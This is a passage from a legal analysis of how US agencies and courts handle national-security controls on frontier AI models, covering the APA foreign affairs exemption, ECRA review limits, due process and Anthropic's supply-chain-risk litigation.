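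Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It also deals only with hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws.

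OIRA has no obvious role here. The president's order is not an agency rule, and the framework is not presented as legally binding. The agencies that designed the framework therefore did not have to publish an analysis or take comments.

Officials did not publish the framework either. They reportedly finished it in early August, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). The text was still not public on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

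Critics call the arrangement licensing in practice because developers have reason to think they cannot refuse. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. While GPT-5.6 was waiting for approval, Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the arrangement amounted to licensing. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

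Kessler came close to confirming the critics' view at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order. His reply suggests that a developer may decline the review but then risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

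The Center for American Progress article calls the June letter a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create licensing. This goes too far as a legal claim, because the promise limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including Commerce's power to send is-informed letters. The criticism is more persuasive in practice, because a developer deciding whether to release a model cares much more about whether the government can stop the release than about which legal provision it would use.

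This still differs from a real licensing system, in which a statute would normally tell a company what it must show to get a licence, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. The five senators asked the administration for all three. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they press a developer, formally or informally, to modify a model, and how they record such requests. Without a record, neither Congress nor another developer can find out what the government asked for. Kessler did tell Congress that the controls on Anthropic were a step towards objective standards across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Classified tests could provide such standards, but outsiders could not check that officials applied them equally.

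### The NSA's request on cryptography

The government can also make a request without a framework or a regulator's letter. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and cryptography protects nearly all banking, messaging and government traffic.

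The companies replied publicly on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Such a request has no force of law, so OIRA review is even less likely to apply to it than to the June letter. It also concerns research inside the companies, before there is any product to export. If the NSA wanted to make the pause compulsory, an is-informed letter would be poorly suited to the purpose, because a company that keeps its findings among American staff exports nothing. Commerce could still restrict what the companies share with their foreign researchers, and that alone might slow the work considerably.

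## How do courts read the foreign affairs exemption, and would a domestic AI duty fit it?

BIS can skip public comment on export controls because ECRA allows it. To do the same for an AI safety rule made under an ordinary regulatory statute, an agency would have to rely on the APA's own exemptions. The obvious one for a national-security argument covers military and foreign affairs functions. Courts have accepted this exemption for rules that respond to an international crisis, carry out an international agreement or govern foreign missions, but they have become reluctant to accept it for much else. A duty to test AI models before releasing them in the United States would probably fail every test courts use.

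### What Congress exempted in 1946

The APA's rulemaking section, 5 U.S.C. 553, does not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". It also does not apply to the extent that a rule involves agency management or staff, or government property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts.

An agency whose rule is exempt does not have to publish a proposal, take comments or wait the usual 30 days before the rule takes effect. It must still publish the rule, and a court can still review whether the rule is lawful and reasonable, because those requirements come from other sections of the act. The exemption applies only "to the extent" that a rule involves a foreign affairs function, so the agency must take comments on any part that does not.

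Congress reached this wording after years of argument over how far to free defence work from procedure. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Harry Woodring opposed an early bill, warning that it would pull the Army into "a hopeless tangle of red tape". President Roosevelt vetoed a later version, partly because it did not protect civilian departments that did defence work, such as Commerce and Treasury. In the final act, Congress exempted functions instead of naming agencies. Whether the exemption covers a rule therefore depends on the rule's function, regardless of whether the Commerce Department or the Defense Department issues it.

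The Senate committee that reported the Administrative Procedure Act in 1945 said that "foreign affairs functions" should not be read to include everything that extends beyond the country's borders. The committee meant the phrase to cover only affairs that affect relations with other governments so much that, for example, public rulemaking "would clearly provoke definitely undesirable international consequences". The House committee used nearly the same words in 1946, and the attorney general repeated them in a 1947 manual on the act.

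Stephen Migala, a State Department lawyer writing in his own capacity, argues in *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception* (2024) that courts have misunderstood the exemption by relying on these reports. He uses archival records to trace the exemption's wording to a 1937 bill. The year before, the Supreme Court had upheld a presidential ban on certain arms sales in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*, holding that Congress may give the president more freedom in foreign affairs than in domestic ones. Migala argues that the drafters borrowed the Court's distinction and thought its meaning was obvious. He thinks courts should readily accept the exemption in fields that have relied on it for decades and ask further questions only about unusual uses.

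Migala notes that Arthur Bonfield, writing in 1972, relied mainly on the committee reports, dictionaries and surveys of agency practice, while Robert Knowles in 2014 drew on the wartime setting and later court decisions. Donohue also starts from the committee reports, but she concludes that Congress wanted a narrow exemption and that courts have generally narrowed it further over time.

Migala's records are good evidence of where the phrase came from, but members of Congress who voted in 1946 were more likely to have read the committee reports than a draft from nine years earlier. A committee report is not law, though, and the statute's text includes nothing about consequences. This disagreement matters a great deal for visas and sanctions, but much less for a rule about a product that an American company sells to Americans, because both histories distinguish foreign affairs from domestic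 regulation.

### Would public comment cause harm abroad?

Many courts have turned the committees' phrase into a test, asking whether taking public comments on the rule would cause "definitely undesirable international consequences." The test concerns the effects of taking comments, so a rule can be vital to national security and still fail it.

After militants took more than fifty Americans hostage at the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Carter told the attorney general to find Iranian students who had broken the terms of their visas and start deporting them. In *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980), an Iranian national challenged a related immigration directive that the government had issued without taking comments. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the directive because the immigration commissioner was carrying out the president's foreign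 policy. But it warned that the foreign affairs exemption would become "distended" if immigration officials could use it for their work generally.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took up that warning in *Zhang v. Slattery* (1995). In January 1990 the attorney general had issued an interim rule, aimed mainly at China, that let people seek asylum if they feared forced abortion or sterilization under their country's population policies. The court found no evidence that taking comments on the rule would have caused any undesirable consequences. It conceded that judges are poorly placed to gauge foreign sensitivities, but noted that the subject had already been debated nationally for more than six months. An agency writing an AI safety rule would face the same difficulty, because people already argue openly about the dangers of frontier AI.

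The government won in *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008). After the September 11 attacks, it had required certain foreign men and boys over sixteen to register and give fingerprints. As Donohue describes the decision, the Second Circuit named three harms that public rulemaking would have caused. The government might have had to reveal intelligence to explain why it regarded some of a country's citizens as a threat. A public debate about which countries' citizens were dangerous might have damaged relations with those countries. The process would also have delayed efforts to gather intelligence and strengthen defences against another attack.

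*East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2018) concerned a rule that denied asylum to people who crossed the Mexican border outside an official port of entry. The Ninth Circuit refused to let the rule take effect while the case continued. Under its decision, the government can use the exemption if the rule's international consequence is obvious or if officials explain why the rule has to take effect immediately. Asserting that a rule might affect negotiations is not enough.

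Donohue finds that since 1950 courts have accepted the exemption for immigration rules in only two settings: the Iran hostage crisis and the aftermath of September 11. She also notes a 2023 decision in Massachusetts that accepted it for measures following the withdrawal from Afghanistan. In each case, the government was responding to a specific crisis.

The nearest precedent for model weights may be a 2020 case about files for 3D-printed guns. The State and Commerce Departments had changed the export rules for the files, and a federal judge in Washington State held that the exemption did not apply, mainly because there was no evidence that public rulemaking would provoke undesirable international consequences. The Ninth Circuit later reversed the judge's order on the separate ground that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decisions. The judge's reasoning still shows that a court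 may demand evidence even for controls on technology leaving the country.

### Does the rule directly involve foreign affairs?

Other courts ask whether a rule clearly and directly involves a foreign affairs function. In *Mast Industries v. Regan* (1984), importers challenged customs rules that defined which textiles were subject to limits under agreements with other countries. The Court of International Trade rejected their argument that the exemption covered only diplomacy, because Congress had considered and dropped such a limit. It treated the phrase about undesirable consequences as only an example and held that rules enforcing these agreements were directly involved in foreign affairs. But it also said that courts should read the exemption narrowly.

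A year later the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, returned to the phrase about consequences. It allowed the government to impose textile quotas without notice in *American Association of Exporters and Importers v. United States* (1985). The quotas passed both tests, because the court reasoned that thirty days' warning would worsen the market disruption they were meant to stop and hamper the president's foreign policy.

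The government lost under the direct-involvement test in *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020). It had issued an interim final rule denying asylum to most people who reached the southern border through another country without first seeking protection there. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that a rule does not qualify for the exemption merely because it has implications for foreign affairs or relates to national sovereignty.

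In *E.B. v. Department of State* (2022), another Washington judge pointed out that the consequences test would make the exemption redundant, because an agency facing those consequences could already skip public comment under the APA's good-cause exception. Migala calls the direct-involvement test close to a tautology. A court that asks whether a rule directly involves a foreign affairs function still has to decide what such a function is.

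*City of New York v. Permanent Mission of India to the United Nations* (2010) offers a sensible way to combine the tests. New York tried to tax property where foreign missions housed their staff, and the State Department exempted the property without taking comments. The Second Circuit upheld the exemption because relations with foreign missions are core to foreign affairs. It required proof of undesirable consequences only in fields such as immigration, where the link to foreign relations is less direct. Migala proposes a similar approach. An agency that conducts diplomacy would have to prove little, but an agency that regulates AI developers would have to prove much more.

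Which test applies may depend on where a developer sues. Several of the largest developers are based in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, where the agency would have to identify a harmful consequence of taking comments. A developer could usually sue in Washington, D.C., instead, where judges have recently preferred the direct-involvement test.

### Rules that carry out an international agreement

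Courts generally accept the exemption for rules that carry out an international agreement, even when those rules bind American companies at home. *WBEN v. United States* (1968) concerned limits on when and how powerfully American radio stations could broadcast before sunrise, and the government had partly settled those limits with Canada. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Peña* (1994), the exemption covered a rule that recognized Mexican truck drivers' licences under an agreement with Mexico.

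If a rule's claim to the exemption rests on an international agreement, the agreement must exist before the rule is issued. The *Section 301 Cases* (2022) concerned tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods after investigating China's trade practices. The government argued that the exemption applied because the tariffs were part of its dealings with China. The Court of International Trade disagreed because the government had issued the lists of affected goods before the two countries reached a trade agreement, and ongoing negotiations were not enough. The court upheld the tariffs on other grounds, and the Federal Circuit affirmed the result in 2025.

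The government therefore could not skip public comment on an AI rule just because it hoped the rule would help persuade China to adopt a similar one. Its argument would be much stronger if it had already signed an agreement under which each country tests its own frontier models.

### Secretary Rubio's determination

In 2025 the State Department tried to settle the scope of the exemption by announcement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all efforts by any federal agency to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across the country's borders are a foreign affairs function under the APA. He made the determination on 21 February, according to AILA's *DOS Notice of Determination on Foreign Affairs Functions of the United States* (2025), and the Federal Register published it on 14 March. The international education association NAFSA reproduces the main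 passages in its summary, *DOS Determines Immigration APA Foreign Affairs Function*.

He argued that the government's most important task in foreign affairs is to secure the borders and keep Americans safe from dangers abroad, and that this requires many agencies besides his own. He also argued that the State Department "enjoys primacy" among agencies in conducting foreign policy, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Regulations Exempt from Notice and Comment, State Department Declares*. The law firm expected a court challenge.

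The Center for Immigration Studies' *Rubio Declares Most Immigration Actions Exempt from Federal Notice-and-Comment Requirements* makes the best case for the determination. The centre, which favours lower immigration, argues that the secretary of state is the most suitable official to declare what counts as foreign affairs, especially when acting on a presidential order. It cites the Constitution and *Curtiss-Wright* for the president's primary authority over foreign affairs. The argument has some force, because other departments may not know how a rule will affect relations with a particular country. But it better supports deferring to the secretary's view of a particular rule than accepting a blanket statement about every border rule before anyone has written it.

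The important words for AI are "data" and "technology". Cassidy Levy Kent's *"Foreign Affairs" Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules* (2025) noted on the day of publication that the Commerce Department could now claim the exemption for many kinds of trade rules. Commerce gains little from this when it acts under ECRA, but the determination would matter more if an agency used another statute to restrict transfers of model weights or training data abroad.

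Claussen and Meyer object that nearly every agency now regulates something with an international element, so the determination would remove public participation from a great deal of ordinary regulation. They note that Congress deliberately placed some trade work, including the US Trade Representative's, outside the State Department. They also see a tactical purpose in the determination. A company or migrant asking a court to block a rule immediately must show a good chance of winning, and claiming the exemption casts doubt on one of their most reliable arguments, that the agency skipped a required procedure. By Claussen and Meyer's count, challengers defeated 192 of 246 contested agency actions in the first Trump administration, mostly because the agency had skipped such a procedure or reasoned poorly.

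That count includes many cases that would not have been affected by the exemption, which does not excuse poor reasoning. Claussen and Meyer also overstate their case when they say courts have read the exemption narrowly since 1946. Donohue describes several early decisions that read it broadly, including a 1949 immigration case and a 1975 case on textile imports. But the more recent cases support Claussen and Meyer's prediction. So does the Senate committee's warning against treating everything beyond the border as foreign affairs, which Rubio's definition comes close to doing.

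Rulings since the determination have not helped the government. On 8 June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the Trump administration's requirement that employers pay $100,000 when seeking H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers (summarized in Thompson Hine's *Federal Court Strikes Down $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). The government had claimed the foreign affairs exemption, among other defences. The judge applied the consequences test and rejected the claim because the government had offered no evidence that taking comments would cause harm abroad and had not explained why the payment had to start immediately. The judge's discussion of the exemption did not mention Rubio's determination, although an H-1B rule plainly concerns the entry of people. The court then suspended its order while the government sought a longer stay from the First Circuit.

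A judge in Washington, D.C., had earlier ruled for the government in another challenge to the same payment, reasoning that an agency does not violate the APA when it closely follows a lawful order from the president. The judge therefore did not need to read the exemption broadly. This argument might help a president who can impose an AI duty directly under a statute.

Two other decisions from 2026 left the question open. On 5 June a federal judge in Rhode Island found that an immigration agency had no power to suspend decisions on asylum applications, so did not reach the argument that the agency should have taken public comments. In August a New York judge set aside Rubio's suspension of visa processing for people from 75 countries, holding that he had exceeded his statutory authority (PBS News, *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas*, 2026). The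 exemption was of limited value there because Rubio needed a statute that allowed the suspension even if he was free to act without public comment.

Donohue's survey, published in June 2026, cites no court that has adopted the determination.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

Claussen and Meyer call the timing of the determination especially poor because the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, decided in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view informative.

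Donohue thinks *Loper Bright* affects this exemption less than it appears to, and she is probably right. *Chevron* applied only to the statutes that give particular agencies their powers, and the APA is a general law that governs all agencies. Rubio would therefore have had no claim to *Chevron* deference even before 2024. *Loper Bright* rules out extending that deference to him and reinforces what courts already did.

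The decision matters more for how courts read the statute behind an AI rule. Suppose an agency says that an old law on communications or consumer safety lets it require tests of AI models. Before 2024 the agency could have asked a court to accept a reasonable reading of that law, but now it has to persuade the court that its reading is the best one. Donohue gives the example of *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), in which the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash, open-source software that people used to hide the origin of cryptocurrency.

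Courts may still defer to the government on facts. In a 2025 sanctions case that Donohue cites, a judge respected officials' conclusions about evidence that was hard to obtain abroad. If the State Department explained to a court specifically how a public debate would harm relations with a named country, the court would probably take the explanation seriously. It would be less likely to accept a general statement that AI is important to national security.

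### The military function

An agency might instead argue that an AI rule involves a military function. Courts readily accept that argument for rules on military justice, the vaccination of service members and military installations. In *United States v. Ventura-Melendez* (2003), for instance, the First Circuit upheld a security zone beside a Navy firing range, likening the decision to create it to choosing targets.

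Civilian agencies can perform military functions too, as the Department of Energy does when it designs and tests nuclear weapons. But a rule must be closely connected to the military function to qualify for the exemption. *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995) concerned a rule affecting contractors who guarded a nuclear weapons site. The government argued that the department could not do its military work safely without guards. The Ninth Circuit held that the guards' work was too remote from the military function, because the government's reasoning would also cover cooks and window washers. Since that rule did not qualify, a rule about a chatbot sold to the public very probably would not either.

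### The three imagined rules

The table applies these readings to the imagined export, incident and testing rules, assuming that the agency cannot use ECRA's own exemption.

| Rule | Would taking comments cause harm abroad? | Does it directly involve foreign affairs? | Does Rubio's determination cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export of model weights | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
| Reports of theft and serious accidents | Hard to show | At most, the part on theft by foreign governments | Mostly not |
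| Tests before a US release | Very hard to show | No | Not on its ordinary meaning |

The agency's best argument for the export rule is that foreign buyers could copy the weights during the comment period. Migala makes a similar point about financial sanctions, which the Treasury issues without warning so that targets cannot move their assets. The argument is stronger for weights, which a company can send abroad in hours, than for chips, which it has to ship. A court might still ask why this is an international consequence and not simply good cause for acting quickly, and why the agency needed to restrict exports to friendly countries without notice.

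The incident rule is harder to defend as exempt. In *Rajah*, the government had to explain why it considered people from particular countries dangerous. An agency could propose a duty to report every theft of weights within three days without accusing any country, and the public could discuss it without offending a foreign government. The agency could claim the exemption for a separate duty to report thefts by named foreign governments, but under the "to the extent" wording it would still have to take comments on the duty to report accidents.

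The testing rule is the hardest to fit within the exemption because the regulated activity does not involve foreign relations. An American company would test its own model in the United States before selling it to American customers. The danger would be the same whether the model helped an American or a foreigner make a biological weapon. The agency would not be carrying out a decision about another country. Foreign governments would have no obvious reason to object to public discussion of the tests, and allied governments might want to comment.

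The agency could argue that public comments would reveal which biological tasks it considers most dangerous, and that foreign weapons programmes could use that information. This is a serious concern and resembles the first harm in *Rajah*. But the agency could take comments on who must test, when and at what cost, while keeping the test questions secret, much as BIS planned to do with the questions in its 2024 reporting proposal. A court would probably expect an agency to try this before skipping comments entirely.

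There is a better argument for models whose weights the developer publishes online. Anyone in the world can download them, so releasing them in the United States also transfers technology abroad. A rule requiring tests before such a release could fall within Rubio's determination and would resemble an export control. However, the same reasoning would make almost any rule about online publishing a matter of foreign affairs, the kind of loose interpretation the Senate committee warned against. The argument is also weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers and is offered only to American users.

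An agency that is unsure whether its rule qualifies can claim the exemption and take comments anyway. According to NAFSA, the State Department did this for a 2014 rule on exchange visitors. The department maintained that the programme was a foreign affairs function, but it still published a proposal and allowed 60 days for comments. Doing the same for the testing rule would delay it by some months. If the agency skipped comments and a court rejected the exemption, it could lose the rule and have to start again.

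## What can still be challenged in court?

The APA's foreign affairs exemption lets an agency skip public comment, but courts can still review the rule and strike it down. ECRA removes both public comment and APA review for the rules BIS issues under it.

Security agencies lose such cases fairly often. Donohue refers to hundreds of cases that apply the APA to them. In 2014, for example, a federal court in Oregon held that the process for contesting placement on the No Fly List violated the APA, and the government then changed the process.

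The APA does not cover the president's own decisions. Donohue traces this to *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), which lower courts limit to cases where the president has final responsibility for the last step that affects the parties. If a statute let the president impose a testing duty and the president signed it personally, a developer could bring constitutional claims but could not argue under the APA that the duty was arbitrary. The developer could probably make that argument if Commerce issued the same duty under delegated power.

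| Legal basis of the agency's action | Can a court ask whether it was arbitrary? | How does a court treat a claim that the agency exceeded the statute? | Do constitutional claims survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute plus the APA exemption | Yes | Ordinary review | Yes |
| ECRA | No | Only clear and extreme violations count | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Ordinary review | Yes |
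| IEEPA | Yes | Ordinary review | Yes |

### Exceeding the statute under ECRA

ECRA exempts BIS's functions under the act from the APA's chapter on court review, so a company cannot win by showing that BIS ignored evidence or overlooked a better alternative. Even if Anthropic had proved in June 2026 that several rival models found the same software flaws as Fable 5, that alone would not have given a judge grounds to set the letter aside.

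A company can still argue that BIS acted outside its powers, but this claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), BIS had restricted exports to a yarn-spinning company in Xinjiang over allegations of forced labour. The company pointed out that ECRA's provision for listing foreign companies refers to a policy about weapons, terrorism and military threats, not human rights. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing. A challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The company could not show this because other parts of ECRA include human rights among the purposes of export control and give the government a general power to take other necessary steps.

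The Supreme Court described claims of this kind as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Recasting them as constitutional claims may not help either, because three D.C. Circuit panels have barred challengers from arguing that the executive violated the separation of powers when the real complaint is that it exceeded a statute. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that these panels applied a 1994 Supreme Court decision, *Dalton v. Specter*, well beyond what it held.

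This standard weakens the objection to the June letter that using a model remotely is not an export, because that objection concerns the scope of a general term rather than a specific prohibition. The missing comment period is a better argument, though Commerce would rely on the word "interim" in section 4817. The argument that comes closest to meeting the *Changji Esquel* standard is that the same section bans controls on informational materials, but a court would have to accept that a model or its answers qualify.

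### Legion's suit against the June letter

Legion LegalTech, an American startup whose software drafts and manages legal cases, raised several of these points in a suit filed in Washington on 23 June 2026. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and IEEPA. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

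Legion was a customer, and Commerce had written only to Anthropic. To sue, Legion had to trace its loss to the government and not to Anthropic's choice to switch the model off for everyone. Legion stated in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat of enforcement. This argument is reasonable because Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones. But Commerce could reply that its letter did not forbid service to an American company's American staff. Legion had a more direct injury through its developers in Canada.

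No court had ruled on these arguments when Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. Once Anthropic restored Fable 5, Legion had the access it wanted and a judge had little left to order. Courts normally dismiss such a case as moot.

There is an exception when the government stops voluntarily and might start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the FBI had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the FBI had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. Legion could cite Kessler's warning to Congress that BIS still had tools to limit the release of models. Commerce could reply that it had evaluated these two models and cleared them. Legion could not easily keep the case going by seeking compensation for lost business, because the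 APA waives the government's immunity only for suits that do not seek money.

A short restriction can therefore do a great deal of damage and end before any judge reviews it.

### Due process

Constitutional claims survive more easily, because courts accept that Congress has barred them only if the statute's language is very clear. The leading security case is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace the Navy used for training. The committee, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects.

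The Defense Production Act bars courts from reviewing the president's decision in such cases, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. It found that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process, because it had not told the company its reasons, shown it the unclassified evidence or given it a chance to respond. The court allowed the government to keep classified evidence secret and did not question the president's judgment that the wind farms were a risk. The parties settled in 2015.

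*Ralls* would have been a good precedent for Anthropic in June. ECRA's bar on judicial review is weaker than the one in *Ralls* because it only exempts actions from the APA. Anthropic also had valuable contracts at stake, and it said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak before the letter arrived. Commerce would have argued that it had to act at once because the public had access to a dangerous model. Courts allow the government to act first and hear the company afterwards in a real emergency, and Commerce could have argued that its almost daily meetings with Anthropic counted as the hearing. If Anthropic had won, it might have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, but the restriction could have stayed in place.

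This protection covers people and companies that the government singles out. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Denver's property owners had no right to individual hearings before the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. Frontier developers would likewise have no due process right to individual hearings before an agency issued a testing rule that covered all of them. So an agency that writes to one developer avoids OIRA review and public comment but takes on a due process risk that it would largely avoid with a general rule.

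### Reports, tests and free speech

Courts can still review rules issued under the Defense Production Act under the APA. If BIS had finished its 2024 reporting rule, a developer could have argued that the threshold of 10^26 operations was arbitrary, or that questions about ordinary product safety did not help administer the act. BIS would have replied that section 705 leaves the need for information to the president's discretion, and a court might then have reviewed the rule less closely.

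A company can also challenge a reporting duty on free-speech grounds, because the duty compels it to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and similar content. BIS's proposed questions were easier to defend because they mostly concerned facts about computing, security and test results, and BIS would have kept the answers confidential. A question asking developers which uses of AI they consider harmful would be much closer to the California law.

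The law is less settled on whether a duty to test or license a model restricts speech. Publishing weights looks more like expression than selling access to a chatbot does, and developers would rely on decisions from the 1990s that treated encryption code as speech. But in 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The government may win even if a rule restricts speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and gave considerable weight to Congress's concern about Chinese access to users' data. An agency would do best with a rule that applied to dangerous capabilities regardless of a developer's opinions.

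### Anthropic and the supply-chain designations

Courts have already disagreed about a security decision against an American AI company. After Anthropic rejected Hegseth's February ultimatum, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

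He used two statutes. One was section 3252 of title 10, which deals with risks to the Pentagon's own sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in federal court in San Francisco. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives a company 60 days to file a challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic started both cases on 9 March.

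Anthropic won the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the Northern District of California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before deploying it. The government stopped defending the memorandum's claim and relied on a loss of trust instead.

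Lin ruled for Anthropic on free speech because the memorandum gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for treating it as a greater risk. She did not believe that Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude alone had caused the designation, because they had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the company's work. She also treated Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against him, because an official who thinks a company might sabotage its software would be unlikely to order it to supply more.

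On due process, Lin relied on *Ralls* and on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier. The D.C. Circuit had held that Hesai had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the Pentagon publicly labelled it a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection. She also held that Hegseth had exceeded section 3252 and acted arbitrarily, and that he had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

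Anthropic lost the second case. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military technology during a conflict (order quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September, the court denied Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

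The 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "otherwise manipulate", which Anthropic argued require hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that a supplier could now become a security risk by openly enforcing its licence terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point, reading the act as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. The majority also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

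The conflict stems partly from differences between the statutes. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" may do, while the 2018 act concerns "any person", which makes it easier to apply to a domestic company with no hostile purpose. The wording does not explain why the two courts also drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's reasons for acting. Both accepted that judges should defer on national security, but Lin still checked whether the record supported the alleged danger. The majority in Washington, by CCIA's account, gave the Pentagon "more deference" because its decision involved a security assessment.

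Anthropic is an American company, but the D.C. Circuit still did not review the Pentagon's decision sceptically. The court's ruling is weaker support for a rule on AI safety than it may seem, because the Pentagon was deciding what to allow in its own supply chain. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers freely. An agency that tells developers what they may sell to the public is regulating them, and a court has less reason to give it the freedom a buyer has. A challenger would have less evidence of retaliation, though, against a general rule than against an order aimed at one company that had publicly criticized the government.

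On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. If the court agrees, it would ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment while it reconsiders.

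### IEEPA and the tariff decision

IEEPA does not bar review under the APA, and courts have enforced its limits. In 2020 Commerce used the act to try to ban TikTok from American app stores. A federal judge in Washington blocked the ban because it probably violated the act's protections for informational materials and personal communications.

The Supreme Court enforced a more basic limit in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Court held 6–3 that this power does not include tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that tariffs are a tax, and that the Constitution leaves taxation to Congress. He also noted that IEEPA's long list of powers does not mention tariffs and that no earlier president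 had used the act to impose them.

Roberts and two other justices also applied the major questions doctrine. Three more agreed with the result but thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs. The Court therefore did not settle whether agencies need especially clear authority under other security statutes. Its reading of the text still matters for those statutes, because six justices refused to give an ordinary word a broader meaning because of a declared emergency.

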